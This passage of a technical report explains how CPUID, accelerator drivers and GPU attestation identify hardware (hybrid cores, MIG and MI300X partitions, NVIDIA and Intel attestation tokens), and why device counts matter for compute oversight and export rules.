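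Hypervisors have more control over what CPUID reports. When software in a virtual machine on an Intel processor executes CPUID, the processor always pauses the virtual machine and passes control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor looks up the requested leaf in a table, puts its chosen values in the four registers and resumes the virtual machine. If the table gives the same description for every virtual processor, the software cannot tell from CPUID whether it is on a P-core or an E-core. In the notation used for fingerprints, v(m, c) no longer depends on *c*.

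The result stays the same only if the table does. If a hypervisor filled in the cache sizes by copying them from whichever core it was running on, it would report the same sizes throughout a session but perhaps different ones after a restart. A hypervisor also has to handle mixed hardware itself before it can hide it from other software, and ESXi could not handle it without a workaround.

### CPUID in confidential virtual machines

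Software in an ordinary virtual machine has to accept the hypervisor's description of the processor. A confidential virtual machine is for customers who do not trust the company that runs the server. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and prevents the host, meaning the hypervisor and the rest of the server's software, from reading it. The host could still supply false CPUID values, so AMD and Intel both restrict which values it can supply.

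AMD's system is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). Before the virtual machine starts, the host can submit a table of proposed CPUID values, and the security processor applies the optional check described earlier. If the host has asked to intercept CPUID, the processor raises an exception inside the virtual machine when a program there executes the instruction. The virtual machine's operating system handles the exception by taking the answer from the checked table, without consulting the host.

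The check on feature flags stops the host from adding features, but the host can still hide one that the hardware has, as cloud companies do on purpose. In practice, a shared table also can't contain the numbers that distinguish logical processors, because they have to differ from one virtual processor to the next. Linux still gets these numbers from the host, so the customer has to rely on a party they don't trust for that part of the processor's description.

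Intel's system, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), puts Intel-signed software called the TDX module between the host and the virtual machine. The module handles most CPUID requests itself. It takes some values from the hardware, fixes others, and lets the host choose the rest, within limits, when creating the virtual machine. For leaves the module doesn't handle, it raises an exception in the virtual machine's operating system, which can request the values from the host. Linux does this only for a range of leaves reserved for information about the hypervisor, and returns zeros for anything else.

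The TDX module also compares certain CPUID values across the server's logical processors when it starts up, and reports an error if they are inconsistent. ESXi likewise requires uniform processors at startup. This requirement seldom causes trouble on the servers they were built for, because the cores in those servers share one design. AMD's table and Intel's module prevent the host from misreporting certain information about the processor, but neither was designed to describe a mixed chip in full.

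### Different cores with the same description

Making the reports agree also causes problems for software that needs to know how the cores differ. Intel's Meteor Lake laptop processors, released in late 2023, have three kinds of core: P-cores, E-cores and low-power E-cores. The low-power E-cores use the same design as the ordinary E-cores, but they are on a different tile (one of several pieces of silicon in the package) and cannot use the large third-level cache.

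A developer who posted on Intel's support forum as someHiker wrote software that reports processor information, and wanted it to count the cores of each kind. On a Core Ultra 7 155H, leaf 1AH returned 40H on the 12 logical processors of the six P-cores, which have two threads each. It returned 20H on the other ten, which were eight regular efficiency cores and two low-power ones. The developer then tried leaf 1FH, which can describe how cores are divided among tiles, but it gave the same tile for every core. Windows 11 put both kinds of efficiency core in the same efficiency class. A separate scheduling value did distinguish the two low-power cores, but the developer could not rely on it because the software also ran on Linux.

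Intel's support technician suggested an indirect test for low-power cores. If a core returns 20H, the program should check leaf 4 for a third-level cache, which the low-power cores lack. This worked on the machines someHiker had available. But the technician warned that the test applied only to Meteor Lake, so a program should check the model number first. There was also no documented method that would work on future chips, so each new release would need a software update.

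On Alder Lake, the licence software mistook a difference between cores for a difference between computers. On Meteor Lake, a program that relied on core type would treat two kinds of core as the same. The readings were accurate in both cases, but core type identifies a core's design, and the developer needed to know where the core was and what it was connected to.

Cores that share a model number can also differ in ways that matter for security. Linux decides which protections a processor needs partly by looking up its family, model and stepping in a list of known vulnerabilities. Phoronix's *Linux To Incorporate Intel CPU Hybrid Topology For Determining Vulnerabilities/Mitigations* reports that Intel engineers submitted changes that let the kernel consider core type as well. The changes are modest evidence against the claim that P-cores and E-cores had different model numbers, because the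 engineers would then have had little reason to make them.

Core type can also be an unreliable basis for such decisions. In the FreeBSD mailing-list thread *Status of Intel Hybrid CPU support (Alder Lake/Raptor Lake) support*, a user who had been running a Core i9-12900KF with its E-cores disabled reported that a patch aimed at E-cores had stopped all the system crashes. Another participant found that the patch's test for small cores also matched the N6005, an older, non-hybrid Intel processor, and that FreeBSD crashed on it. The N6005 returned 20H as its core type, as an Alder Lake E-core does. The value correctly identified the family of core, but the patch needed to identify the particular cores with the fault.

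Consistent values can also be wrong. Intel's specification update lists a defect that makes CPUID report an incorrect value for part of the load DTLB, a small store of recent address translations that the processor uses when it reads memory. The defect affects all the Alder Lake product lines in the document, and Intel has no plans to fix it. Affected chips could all report the same wrong value, so comparing them might not reveal the error.

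More recently, Intel has begun to inform software explicitly of some differences. It added CPUID fields for "Asymmetric RDT" in March 2025, according to the revision history of a programming reference dated June 2026 (Intel, 2026). RDT, or Resource Director Technology, monitors and divides shared resources such as cache space and memory bandwidth. Software can use fields like these to detect when it should not assume that one core's answer holds for the others. In March 2026, Intel moved its explanation of how RDT features can differ within a system into the main manual for x86 programmers.

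## How AI accelerators came to report one chip as several devices, or several dies as one

On a hybrid processor, the description that software receives depends on which core it is running on. With AI accelerators, even the number of devices can vary, so a part sold as one accelerator may appear to a program as one, two, seven or eight devices, depending on the product, the driver version and the machine administrator's settings.

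A package holds one or more dies, and a server holds several packages, each usually on its own board or module. The driver presents this hardware to programs as a list of logical devices, each of which a program can use as if it were a separate accelerator. Vendors choose how much hardware each logical device represents to suit programmers and administrators, so someone who wants to know how many AI chips a company owns first has to find out what one entry in the list stands for.

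### Google's TPUs

Google designs Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) for its own data centres and rents them to cloud customers. A TPU does most of its matrix arithmetic in cores called TensorCores, and several generations have had two per chip. In TPU v4 and v5p, Google joined the two into a single logical core with one memory space, a design it calls MegaCore. In Ironwood, the seventh generation, it returned to separate devices.

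An Ironwood chip consists of two chiplets, dies designed to work together in one package. According to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, each chiplet has one TensorCore and 96 gibibytes of its own memory, and the split makes the chip cheaper and more efficient to manufacture. JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, lists each chiplet as a device, so a virtual machine with four chips has eight JAX devices. Google compares this to programming TPUs from before the fourth generation, such as v3.

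JAX identifies each device by its position. Three coordinates give the chip's place in the network, and on Ironwood a fourth, either 0 or 1, gives the chiplet. A program needs this address to send data to the right neighbour. The coordinates would presumably stay the same if a technician replaced the chip with another of the same type, so they do not identify a particular piece of silicon.

The change makes device counts hard to compare between generations. Google groups TPUs into pods of up to 8,960 chips for v5p and 9,216 for Ironwood. A company that replaced a full v5p pod with a full Ironwood pod would have 3% more chips, but its device list would roughly double, from 8,960 entries to 18,432. Its peak 16-bit compute would rise 5.2 times, from about 4.1 million teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations per second) to 21.3 million. An observer who relied on either the chip count or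 the device count would underestimate this increase.

### Slices of an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature lets several users share one physical GPU. An administrator can split the GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own memory, cache and cores. NVIDIA offers MIG on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. Each instance's name gives its size. On an older A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, "1g.5gb" is one slice of the computing cores with 5 gigabytes of memory, and "7g.40gb" is the whole GPU.

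NVIDIA's management tool prints a universally unique identifier (UUID) for each physical GPU and, below it, another for each MIG device on that GPU. NVIDIA's *MIG Device Names* reproduces the output from a server with eight A100s, each divided differently. It lists 26 MIG devices, some with seven times as many computing slices as others. Anyone with the full output can count either the GPUs or the MIG devices.

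Before driver version R470, the name of a MIG device contained its parent GPU's UUID, followed by two numbers that located the slice. Newer drivers give each MIG device its own UUID, which does not include the parent's. Judging by the format, someone who received 26 of the newer identifiers without the rest of the output could not tell how many GPUs they came from.

The driver version also affects how many devices a program finds. MIG divides a GPU into GPU instances, each with its own share of the memory, and the administrator can split the cores of a GPU instance further into compute instances. In NVIDIA's example, one H100 has five MIG devices, three of which are compute instances inside the same GPU instance. With driver R570, a program written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, can use one compute instance from each GPU instance, so by NVIDIA's rules it would find three devices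 on this card, compared with one under driver R525. The management tool would list one GPU and five MIG devices.

### AMD's MI250X and MI300X

AMD's MI250X contains two compute dies in one package, each with 64 gigabytes of memory. AMD's software lists each die as an independent GPU. For a new server with four MI250 modules, which have the same two-die layout, AMD instructs administrators to check for eight entries and treat any other number as a failure. A count of four would mean that half the dies were missing.

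Each die has its own address on PCI Express, the connection between the server's main processor and its accelerators. In AMD's sample output, the two dies of one module are at addresses 11 and 14, and those of the next are at 32 and 35. An administrator cannot tell from the addresses alone which dies share a module. Each die also reports a device ID, a code for the type of hardware, but the MI250 and the faster MI250X share one code, so software that relied on it could not tell them apart.

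Operators of large machines with these chips have adapted their terminology to the software. Each node of Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, contains four MI250X packages, with eight dies in total. Abraham's *Frontier Architecture Overview* advises users that it is generally easier to call each die a GPU, because that is how it appears to the operating system, the job scheduler and ROCm, AMD's GPU computing software. Each die has a peak of 26.5 double-precision teraflops, so the eight dies in a node have a combined peak of 212.

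AMD made the number of devices a setting on the MI300X. The package contains eight compute dies on top of four base dies, which connect the compute dies to each other and to memory. The driver presents the package as one device by default. AMD's *GPU partitioning* explains that an administrator can instead have it presented as two, four or eight devices, each with an equal share of the compute dies. Three is not an option because eight does not divide evenly by three, but the related MI300A has six compute dies and allows it. The setting applies to the whole package, and the administrator can change it only when no work is running there.

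In the default mode, the driver spreads a program's work across all eight compute dies, and the programmer cannot choose which die does what. With eight partitions, the programmer can assign each piece of work to a particular die and keep its data in nearby memory, which AMD says can improve both memory bandwidth and computing throughput.

What AMD's UUIDs identify also depends on the version of ROCm. Before version 7.0, all the partitions of one package shared a UUID, which represented the physical GPU, but since then each partition has had its own. AMD made the change to match NVIDIA's specification for partitioned devices, and still provides a separate serial number for the package.

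Before ROCm 6.4.1, AMD's management library returned the first partition's device file for every partition in the package. Linux programs access hardware through device files, so software that relied on this value would have mistaken several partitions for one. The fault, which AMD has corrected, affected a path inside the server and not a signed identity.

Only the first partition can report figures for the whole GPU, such as the power the board draws, while the others report only on themselves. A monitoring program with access to only one of the other partitions could not use board power to estimate how hard the whole GPU was working.

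Cloud customers see even less of the hardware's configuration. A hypervisor can assign all or part of an accelerator to a virtual machine as a virtual device. Inside that virtual machine, the partition mode that AMD's tools report does not reflect the host's actual mode. AMD says this is intentional, because the hypervisor withholds the host's configuration for security reasons. A customer would therefore need other evidence to confirm how much of an MI300X they had rented.

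Amazon's Trainium2 chips, by contrast, have a setting that combines cores. Each chip has eight physical cores, and by default Amazon's software joins them in pairs, so a program addresses four logical cores. A customer can turn the pairing off and address all eight.

### Blackwell's two dies and the names of NVIDIA's racks

NVIDIA's Blackwell data-centre packages also contain two compute dies, but they appear to software as one GPU. For *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented a B200 from a cloud provider. It appeared as one device with one UUID, although their timing tests could distinguish its two halves.

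A package with two compute dies appears as one device if it is a B200 and as two if it is an MI250X or an Ironwood. Memory may explain part of the difference. Each die of an MI250X and each chiplet of an Ironwood has its own memory, so a programmer has to decide where to put the data. The two cores of a TPU v5p share one memory space and appear as one device. But this is only a tendency, since an MI300X can appear as eight devices that share one pool of memory.

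NVIDIA announced in March 2025 that it would change what it counts as a GPU. At the company's conference, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of Blackwell, "We call that one chip a GPU. And that was wrong." He said the practice confused the names of systems built with NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA's GPUs, according to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. Blackwell would keep its old names, but from the next generation, Rubin, each die would count as a GPU, because the way NVIDIA assembles dies into packages could change from time to time.

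Under the new rule, NVIDIA named its first Rubin rack Vera Rubin NVL144, after its 144 dies. In September 2025, it still used that number in the name of a related product, the Vera Rubin NVL144 CPX (NVIDIA, 2025). By January 2026, NVIDIA had renamed the rack Vera Rubin NVL72 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production*, 2026), and its product page now lists 72 Rubin GPUs. The company returned to counting packages, apparently because naming the racks after dies had been too large a departure from earlier names, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026).

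The reversal gave the name NVL144 a second meaning. NVIDIA plans a larger rack, Kyber, for Rubin Ultra. In 2025 the company called this system NVL576, counting four compute dies in each of its 144 packages, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) gives the new name as Kyber NVL144.

| Name | When NVIDIA used it | Packages in the rack | Compute dies in the rack |
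|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | 2025 | 72 | 144 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2025 | 144 | 576 |
| Kyber NVL144 (Rubin Ultra) | 2026 | 144 | 576 |

In the March 2026 keynote, reproduced in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), Huang said optical links could extend the 72-GPU design to "NVLink 576". This presumably means eight linked racks of 72 GPUs each, whereas a year earlier 576 had described a single rack.

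Software does not use these product names to identify hardware, but they could still cause trouble in paperwork. Suppose a company declared in 2025 that it would install ten NVL144 racks, and an inspector in 2026 found ten racks labelled NVL72. Half the GPUs would seem to be missing, though the company had installed what it promised. An inspector who applied the 2025 meaning to a Kyber NVL144 would make a larger error and record only a quarter of its dies.

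### One server counted as 8 devices or 64

The table shows how much the counts can differ for the same hardware, a server with eight MI300X packages. *P* is the peak compute of one package. The last two columns follow from AMD's description of its UUIDs before and after ROCm 7.0.

| Devices per package | Devices on the server | Peak compute per device | Total peak compute | Different UUIDs before ROCm 7.0 | Different UUIDs since ROCm 7.0 |
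|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | *P* | 8*P* | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | *P*/2 | 8*P* | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 32 | *P*/4 | 8*P* | 8 | 32 |
| 8 | 64 | *P*/8 | 8*P* | 8 | 64 |

For a server with *n* packages, each split into *k* equal devices, the total is

(n × k) × (P / k) = n × P

The *k* cancels out because the same compute dies are present in every mode. Partitioning may change a particular program's actual speed, since it affects how efficiently the program uses memory, but it does not change the peak speed.

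A rule written per device does depend on *k*. Suppose a regulator required companies to register any server with more than 32 accelerators, and took the count from the driver. The server would be exempt with its default settings, but would be wrongly flagged for registration once an administrator split each package into eight. Now suppose the rule instead covered any accelerator with a peak of at least *P*/2. It would cover all eight devices with the default settings but none of the 64 after the split, so it would miss hardware it was meant to cover, even though the company had the same computing power as before.

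The UUIDs could cause an error more like the game failures. Suppose an inventory system adds an entry for each unfamiliar UUID. On the server already split into 64 devices, it would find 8 UUIDs under ROCm 6.4 and 64 after an update to ROCm 7.0. At least 56 of them would be new, so the inventory would list dozens of accelerators that don't exist. Like the licence software on Alder Lake, it would treat differences within one piece of hardware as differences between several. This example is an inference from AMD's documentation, not a reported incident.

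Accelerators resemble Alder Lake only in part. Alder Lake's CPUID values could change as the scheduler moved a thread, which the PC's owner had no reason to expect. The number of devices on an accelerator changes only when someone alters a setting, updates the software or installs a different product. Vendors document these changes and mostly provide a second identifier for the physical part. A count goes wrong only if the person or program checking relies on an identifier for the wrong unit.

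| Identifier | What it belongs to |
|---|---|
| TPU coordinates in JAX | A position in the network: one chiplet on Ironwood, one chip on v5p |
| NVIDIA GPU UUID | The physical GPU, which on a B200 is a package with two dies |
| NVIDIA MIG UUID | One slice of a GPU |
| AMD device ID on the MI250 and MI250X | A type of hardware shared by both products |
| AMD PCI address on the MI250X | One die |
| AMD UUID on the MI300X | The package before ROCm 7.0, one partition since |
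| AMD serial number on the MI300X | The package |

None of these identifiers is a signature. A signed device key would be harder to forge, but a verifier counting keys would still need to know whether each belonged to a die, a package or a board.

### Choosing a unit

Supercomputing centres have had to decide what counts as one GPU in order to charge for their machines. LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, has 2,978 nodes with four MI250X packages each, or 11,912 packages. According to LUMI's *GPU nodes*, its scheduler treats each of a package's two dies as a GPU. That makes 23,824 GPUs. But LUMI's *Billing policy* defines a GPU-hour as the use of a whole package for an hour, and charges half a GPU-hour for an hour on one die. LUMI therefore uses "GPU" for two different units, and users can convert between them because the policy gives the rate.

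The bills are still a poor record of how much computing took place. LUMI bills 24 GPU-hours for a job that uses two dies for a day. It bills the same for a day-long job that uses one die but reserves 128 gigabytes of the server's memory, because that leaves less memory for other users. In one part of the machine, LUMI charges for all four packages in a node even if the job asked for fewer. An auditor who estimated the size of a training run from these bills could overstate it.

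GRNET, which runs a national supercomputer in Greece, charges for MIG slices by size. Under its *Billing Policy*, an hour on a whole A100 costs 32 units, and an hour on a slice costs 4, 8 or 16. Seven of the smallest slices, the most that fit on one GPU, cost 28 units an hour, so the units billed only approximately track the number of physical GPUs used.

Oversight of AI chips could be based on the number of dies, the number of packages or the total operations per second, none of which changes when an administrator switches the partition mode. A definition based on dies has to specify which ones count, since an MI300X has eight compute dies but twelve dies if the base dies are included, not counting memory. Packages are easier to count because an inspector can see them and a manufacturer can record each one it ships. But packages differ greatly in computing power, so limiting their number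 would encourage companies to buy more powerful ones.

Total operations per second is the best measure of capacity, provided that the rule specifies the numerical precision. An Ironwood chip can perform 2,307 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 4,614 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so without a stated precision, two people could honestly report figures that differ by a factor of two. A registry would also need package identities, because total operations per second does not identify the individual chips a company holds.

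US export controls combine a physical unit with a measure of compute. The rules that the Commerce Department issued in October 2023 use a figure called total processing performance (TPP). In simplified form, it is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

To calculate TPP, the rules multiply operations per second by bit length, add up the results for all the processing units on an integrated circuit, and take the highest total if the chip supports several bit lengths. Their definition of an integrated circuit includes multichip circuits, in which several dies share a common base. In effect, TPP is counted per package, and splitting the package into logical devices in software doesn't change it. Multiplying by bit length also gives the same TPP for Ironwood's 16-bit and 8-bit figures, since 2,307 × 16 and 4,614 × 8 both equal 36,912.

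One threshold in those rules is a TPP of 4,800. (A lower threshold, which this example leaves aside, applies to chips with high performance for their area.) A TPU v5p has a peak of 459 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 7,344. Because the rule adds up the performance of the whole circuit, the chip exceeds the threshold whether Google's software presents its two TensorCores as one logical core or two. If the rule applied to devices instead, and the software presented each core as a device, each would have a TPP of 3,672 and fall below the threshold.

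## 2022 to 2026: signed identity for AI accelerators

The device lists, addresses and UUIDs that accelerator drivers provide are self-reports. NVIDIA added remote attestation with Hopper, its 2022 generation of data-centre GPUs, which includes the H100.

NVIDIA built this for its customers' security. A company running a private model in someone else's data centre can put its software in a confidential virtual machine, but the model must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU processes it. The company therefore wants evidence about the GPU before sending the model. NVIDIA released the first version of this protection in 2023.

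NVIDIA publishes overviews of the system but leaves many details undocumented. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together much of the rest from patents, the open-source parts of the driver and experiments on an H100.

### From the fused key to the signed report

NVIDIA burns each GPU's device identity key into fuses during manufacture, and nobody can change it afterwards. According to Gu and colleagues, only a security processor inside the GPU can access the key, so neither the driver nor the server's owner can read it.

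The GPU signs its reports with a second key. It derives this attestation key from a secret in the fuses and measurements of some of its firmware:

attestation key = D(fused secret, firmware measurements)

D always gives the same result for the same inputs. The device identity key signs a certificate for the public half of the attestation key, which links each report to the chip. AMD's server processors derive their signing key in a similar way.

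A GPU's attestation key changes when the firmware that goes into D is updated, but its device identity key stays the same. A registry indexed by attestation key would then list the same GPU twice, an error like the one in the games on Alder Lake. The device identity key is therefore the safer index. This risk is an inference from the design, and there is no known case of it.

To check an H100, verification software inside the confidential virtual machine collects five certificates. The GPU provides two, for its attestation key and device identity key. The driver provides the other three, ending with NVIDIA's root certificate. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the software replaces the root with its own copy. It then checks the signatures and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether any certificate has been revoked.

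Next, the software sends a nonce and requests the report. The GPU returns 64 records, each with a hash of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware.

### Reference manifests and the token

The verifier uses those two version numbers to fetch reference integrity manifests from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. Each is a signed file that lists the hashes NVIDIA accepts. If even one hash does not match, the verifier treats the GPU as not being in the expected state.

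A customer can run these checks locally or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which returns the result as a signed token, a short file of named fields. Even a local check depends on NVIDIA for the manifests and the revocation status of certificates. A customer who uses the remote service relies on NVIDIA to vouch for the hardware, supply the reference values and verify the evidence.

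A GPU can fail a check without any tampering. Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service also handles GPU evidence, gives an example with two GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The second GPU fails even though its certificate is valid, its signature is correct and its nonce matches. Those checks establish which chip it is, but the manifest versions do not match the versions the GPU reported. The first GPU passes, although both report the same driver and VBIOS versions.

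The example is only an illustration, but an operator who got this result from real hardware would have to find out whether someone had altered the second GPU or the verifier had raised a false alarm by using the wrong manifests. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists many supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and operating mode, and the reference values have to cover all of them.

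### Which fields identify the model and which the chip

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the token. The table shows the most relevant ones, with the values from Intel's example in which both GPUs pass.

| Field | What it describes | Values for the two GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| `hwmodel` | The GPU model | GB100 for both |
| `ueid` (universal entity ID) | The individual GPU | A different number for each |
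| `oemid` | The firmware's manufacturer | 5703 for both |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | The software state | The same for both |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the manifests | "success" for both |
| `eat_nonce` | The request that the evidence answers | The same for both |

To count chips, a verifier should count distinct `ueid` values, since any number of GPUs can share a model. The IETF (2026) makes the same distinction in its draft format for reference values, where similar devices share a "class ID". The model field also needs interpretation, because GB100 is the name of a chip design, while Intel's list of supported products calls the GPU a B200. An inspector with a list of purchases would have to know to match the two names.

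Version 1 of the token included the UUID that NVIDIA's management tool prints, but the field lists for versions 2 and 3 omit it. An operator whose inventory uses UUIDs therefore needs a separate record of which `ueid` belongs to which UUID.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes another format, intended for Microsoft's Azure cloud, which gives a joint result for Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The verifier copies the GPU's manufacturer and model directly from the evidence, but in the sample token the number identifying the individual GPU appears instead in the comparison with reference values.

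That sample also contains a mismatch. Its encoded model field decodes to GH100, the Hopper design, but the reference comparison names GB100, the Blackwell design, and the overall status is still "affirming". This is almost certainly a mistake in a hand-made example and isn't evidence of a problem in real GPUs, but a verifier could catch such a contradiction by comparing the two names.

Written definitions can also fall behind the hardware. NVIDIA still defines its architecture check as confirming that a GPU is "either AMPERE or HOPPER", two older generations. In Intel's example, the same check returns true for two Blackwell GPUs, so the software has evidently been updated. A verifier written from the definition alone would reject every genuine Blackwell GPU.

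### One answer for the whole GPU

An H100 distributes a program's work among 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its computing. An NVIDIA GPU's identity comes from a certified key in its security hardware, so unlike a CPUID value, it does not depend on which multiprocessors run the customer's work. In the notation used for fingerprints, v(m, c) is the same for every *c*, so moving work around the chip cannot make one GPU look like two. This follows from the design, although NVIDIA's documents do not make the comparison.

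A B200 has two compute dies, but each GPU in Intel's example has one `ueid`, which suggests that the signed identity belongs to the whole package. If so, splitting a GPU into MIG slices should not give it more device identity keys.

### Attesting several parts as one system

A GPU depends on a CPU to load its programs and data, and large models need many GPUs. Birkholz and colleagues define a composite device as one whose trustworthiness depends on the appraisal of all its parts. Their example is a large network router made of a chassis and several cards. One part, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and passes it to the verifier.

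How the parts fit together is less settled. In *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters*, Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues (2026) set out to clarify the definition of a composite attester and sort such devices into classes. They moved the work to a wiki in August 2026 and left the draft as a pointer to it.

NVIDIA's Protected PCIe (PPCIE) mode for Hopper puts eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them in one confidential virtual machine. A separate tool checks this arrangement, according to the package page *nv ppcie verifier*. In the sample output in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the tool counts the devices, generates a nonce and collects evidence from all eight GPUs. It then generates a second nonce for the four switches. After both groups pass, it checks the topology, meaning how the devices are connected.

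Twelve valid reports show that twelve genuine devices responded, but those devices could be in different servers. The topology check confirms that they are, in NVIDIA's description, "securely connected to the expected configuration". NVIDIA's token format has an optional field for the interfaces between a GPU and the switches, so the check presumably compares what the GPUs and the switches report about each other. Every GPU in these servers connects to all four switches, so there are 8 × 4 = 32 GPU-switch pairs to confirm.

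The CPU needs its own evidence. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues described a unified design from Intel and NVIDIA for the H100, and Intel Trust Authority now offers the combined check as a service. The customer's software collects evidence from the confidential virtual machine and from up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the CPU evidence and normally forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, then signs a single token containing both results. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token.

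The combined token does not by itself prove that the CPU and the GPUs are in the same machine. Intel says the GPU server can be "local or remote". In the sample token, the GPUs share one nonce and the CPU section has another, so a reader cannot use the nonces to match the two sets of evidence. The GPU and the confidential virtual machine also exchange keys for an encrypted channel, which is a stronger link. A verifier that trusts the measured software in the virtual machine can rely on that software to open the channel to the GPU that was checked. The token reports the results of the two checks, but the link between the parts depends on the software working correctly. This reading is an inference from Intel's description.

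Kostal and colleagues include an optional field for this link, which records whether all the parts are provably bound to each other as "true", "false" or "unknown". The definition does not cover what counts as proof, so a customer who reads "true" must rely on the verifier's judgement. The customer is supposed to release secrets only if every part is both bound and trusted.

A joint result describes the system only as it was when the software collected the evidence, so the operator must prevent anyone from adding a GPU later without a new check. The summary can also hide details. In the sample from Kostal and colleagues, the overall status is "affirming" even though the CPU's security updates are marked "OutOfDate" and two of the GPU's measured components have no reference values. A customer with stricter standards would have to read the individual fields.

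Intel had to solve a similar problem for multiprocessor servers, where each processor has its own keys but the customer rents one machine. When such a server is first set up, the processors establish shared platform keys. Intel's registration service checks that every processor is genuine and then certifies the platform. The setup also creates a platform instance ID, which Kostal and colleagues say identifies one physical platform. The owner can reset the registration and repeat the setup. A registry that used only this ID would probably then record the same server as a new machine, so it would also need the processors' identities.

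### Which GPUs NVIDIA's attestation covers

Published statements about multi-GPU attestation contradict one another, partly because they describe different products at different times. Ansari (2026) wrote in an April feasibility review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that GPU confidential computing did "not yet support multi-GPU workloads". Ansari took this from an earlier report by Petrie and colleagues and did not test it. In June, Intel's documentation listed multi-GPU attestation for the H100 and the B200.

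The statement was already out of date for Hopper, because NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes listed the eight-GPU mode as a supported feature (NVIDIA, 2025). The same notes limited Blackwell to one GPU per confidential virtual machine, though NVIDIA called this limit temporary. By August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described multi-GPU Blackwell systems with encrypted links between the GPUs, so NVIDIA had evidently lifted the limit by then.

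| Date | Hardware | Documented coverage |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | H100 and H200 | One GPU per confidential virtual machine, or eight GPUs and four switches in one |
| August 2025 | B200 | One GPU per confidential virtual machine |
| May 2026 | Blackwell and Vera Rubin, in Fleet Intelligence | Attestation and monitoring |
| May 2026 | Hopper, in Fleet Intelligence | Monitoring only |
| June 2026 | H100 and B200, in Intel Trust Authority | Up to eight GPUs in one request |
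| August 2026 | Blackwell | Several GPUs with encrypted links between them |

Hopper's naming adds to the confusion. The "CC" (confidential computing) mode covers a single GPU, and the eight-GPU mode has a different name, so someone who read only about CC mode would reasonably conclude that Hopper lacked multi-GPU support. Support also depends on the machine's setup. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but tested only one GPU, because the server's confidential-computing setup did not support the multi-GPU configuration.

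Attesting several GPUs together does not guarantee the same protection for data passing between them. On Hopper, NVIDIA removed encryption from the links between GPUs to improve performance. Kostal and colleagues assume in their draft that GPUs do not share confidential data over those links, which would rule out many large jobs. A customer who sees that eight GPUs have passed attestation therefore also needs to know which mode they are in.

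NVIDIA made its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). It gives data-centre operators an inventory of their GPUs and reports on temperature, power, errors and use. Software on each server collects this information and sends it to NVIDIA. NVIDIA also runs signed integrity checks, daily or on demand, for Blackwell and the generation after it, Vera Rubin.

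Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs without those checks. This is a limit of the service, since other NVIDIA and Intel tools can attest an H100. An operator with both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs would see them in one inventory, but only the Blackwell entries would be backed by signed evidence. The signature on that evidence covers only the integrity check. The power and usage figures come from software on the server, so an outsider should treat them as self-reported.

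Some tools also fail on mixed hardware. Intel's C client returns an error if any GPU in the system belongs to an unsupported generation. VMware's hypervisor likewise stopped on Alder Lake because it required uniform cores. Intel's client fails before it produces a token, which is easier to diagnose than a wrong result.

Ansari's broader concern about scale still holds. Frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators. At eight GPUs per request, a verifier would need 1,250 requests to cover a run on 10,000 GPUs, and would then have to confirm that the servers were working on the same job. NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that the Vera Rubin NVL72 would extend confidential computing to a whole rack. The same run would then involve 139 systems, but each would have more parts to check. NVIDIA's glossary for its rack systems lists separate compute and switch trays, with CPUs, GPUs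 and networking devices combined in the compute trays, and both internal and external roots of trust.

Researchers have also published physical attacks that undermine attestation on some confidential-computing hardware. According to Ansari, today's commercial attestation is still well short of withstanding a government with physical access to the chips, but the gap is narrowing.

### AMD and Google

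AMD's signed reports, described earlier, come from its server processors. Ansari considers them less directly relevant to frontier AI because the attestation is mainly on the CPU side. They can still be checked together with a GPU's report, for instance in a server like the one Gu and colleagues used, which had AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. But a signature from an AMD processor does not identify an AMD accelerator in the same machine. The accelerator would need its own key and certificate.

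Google Cloud's programming interface accepts evidence from eight NVIDIA Hopper GPUs and four NVIDIA switches, the same arrangement that NVIDIA's tool checks. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that handles sensitive requests from users' devices. Google said the service runs on its own TPUs and that devices use remote attestation when they connect to it. Attestation lets a device check the service before sending data, which is a different task from giving an outside inspector a list of individual TPUs.

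### Hiding the individual chip

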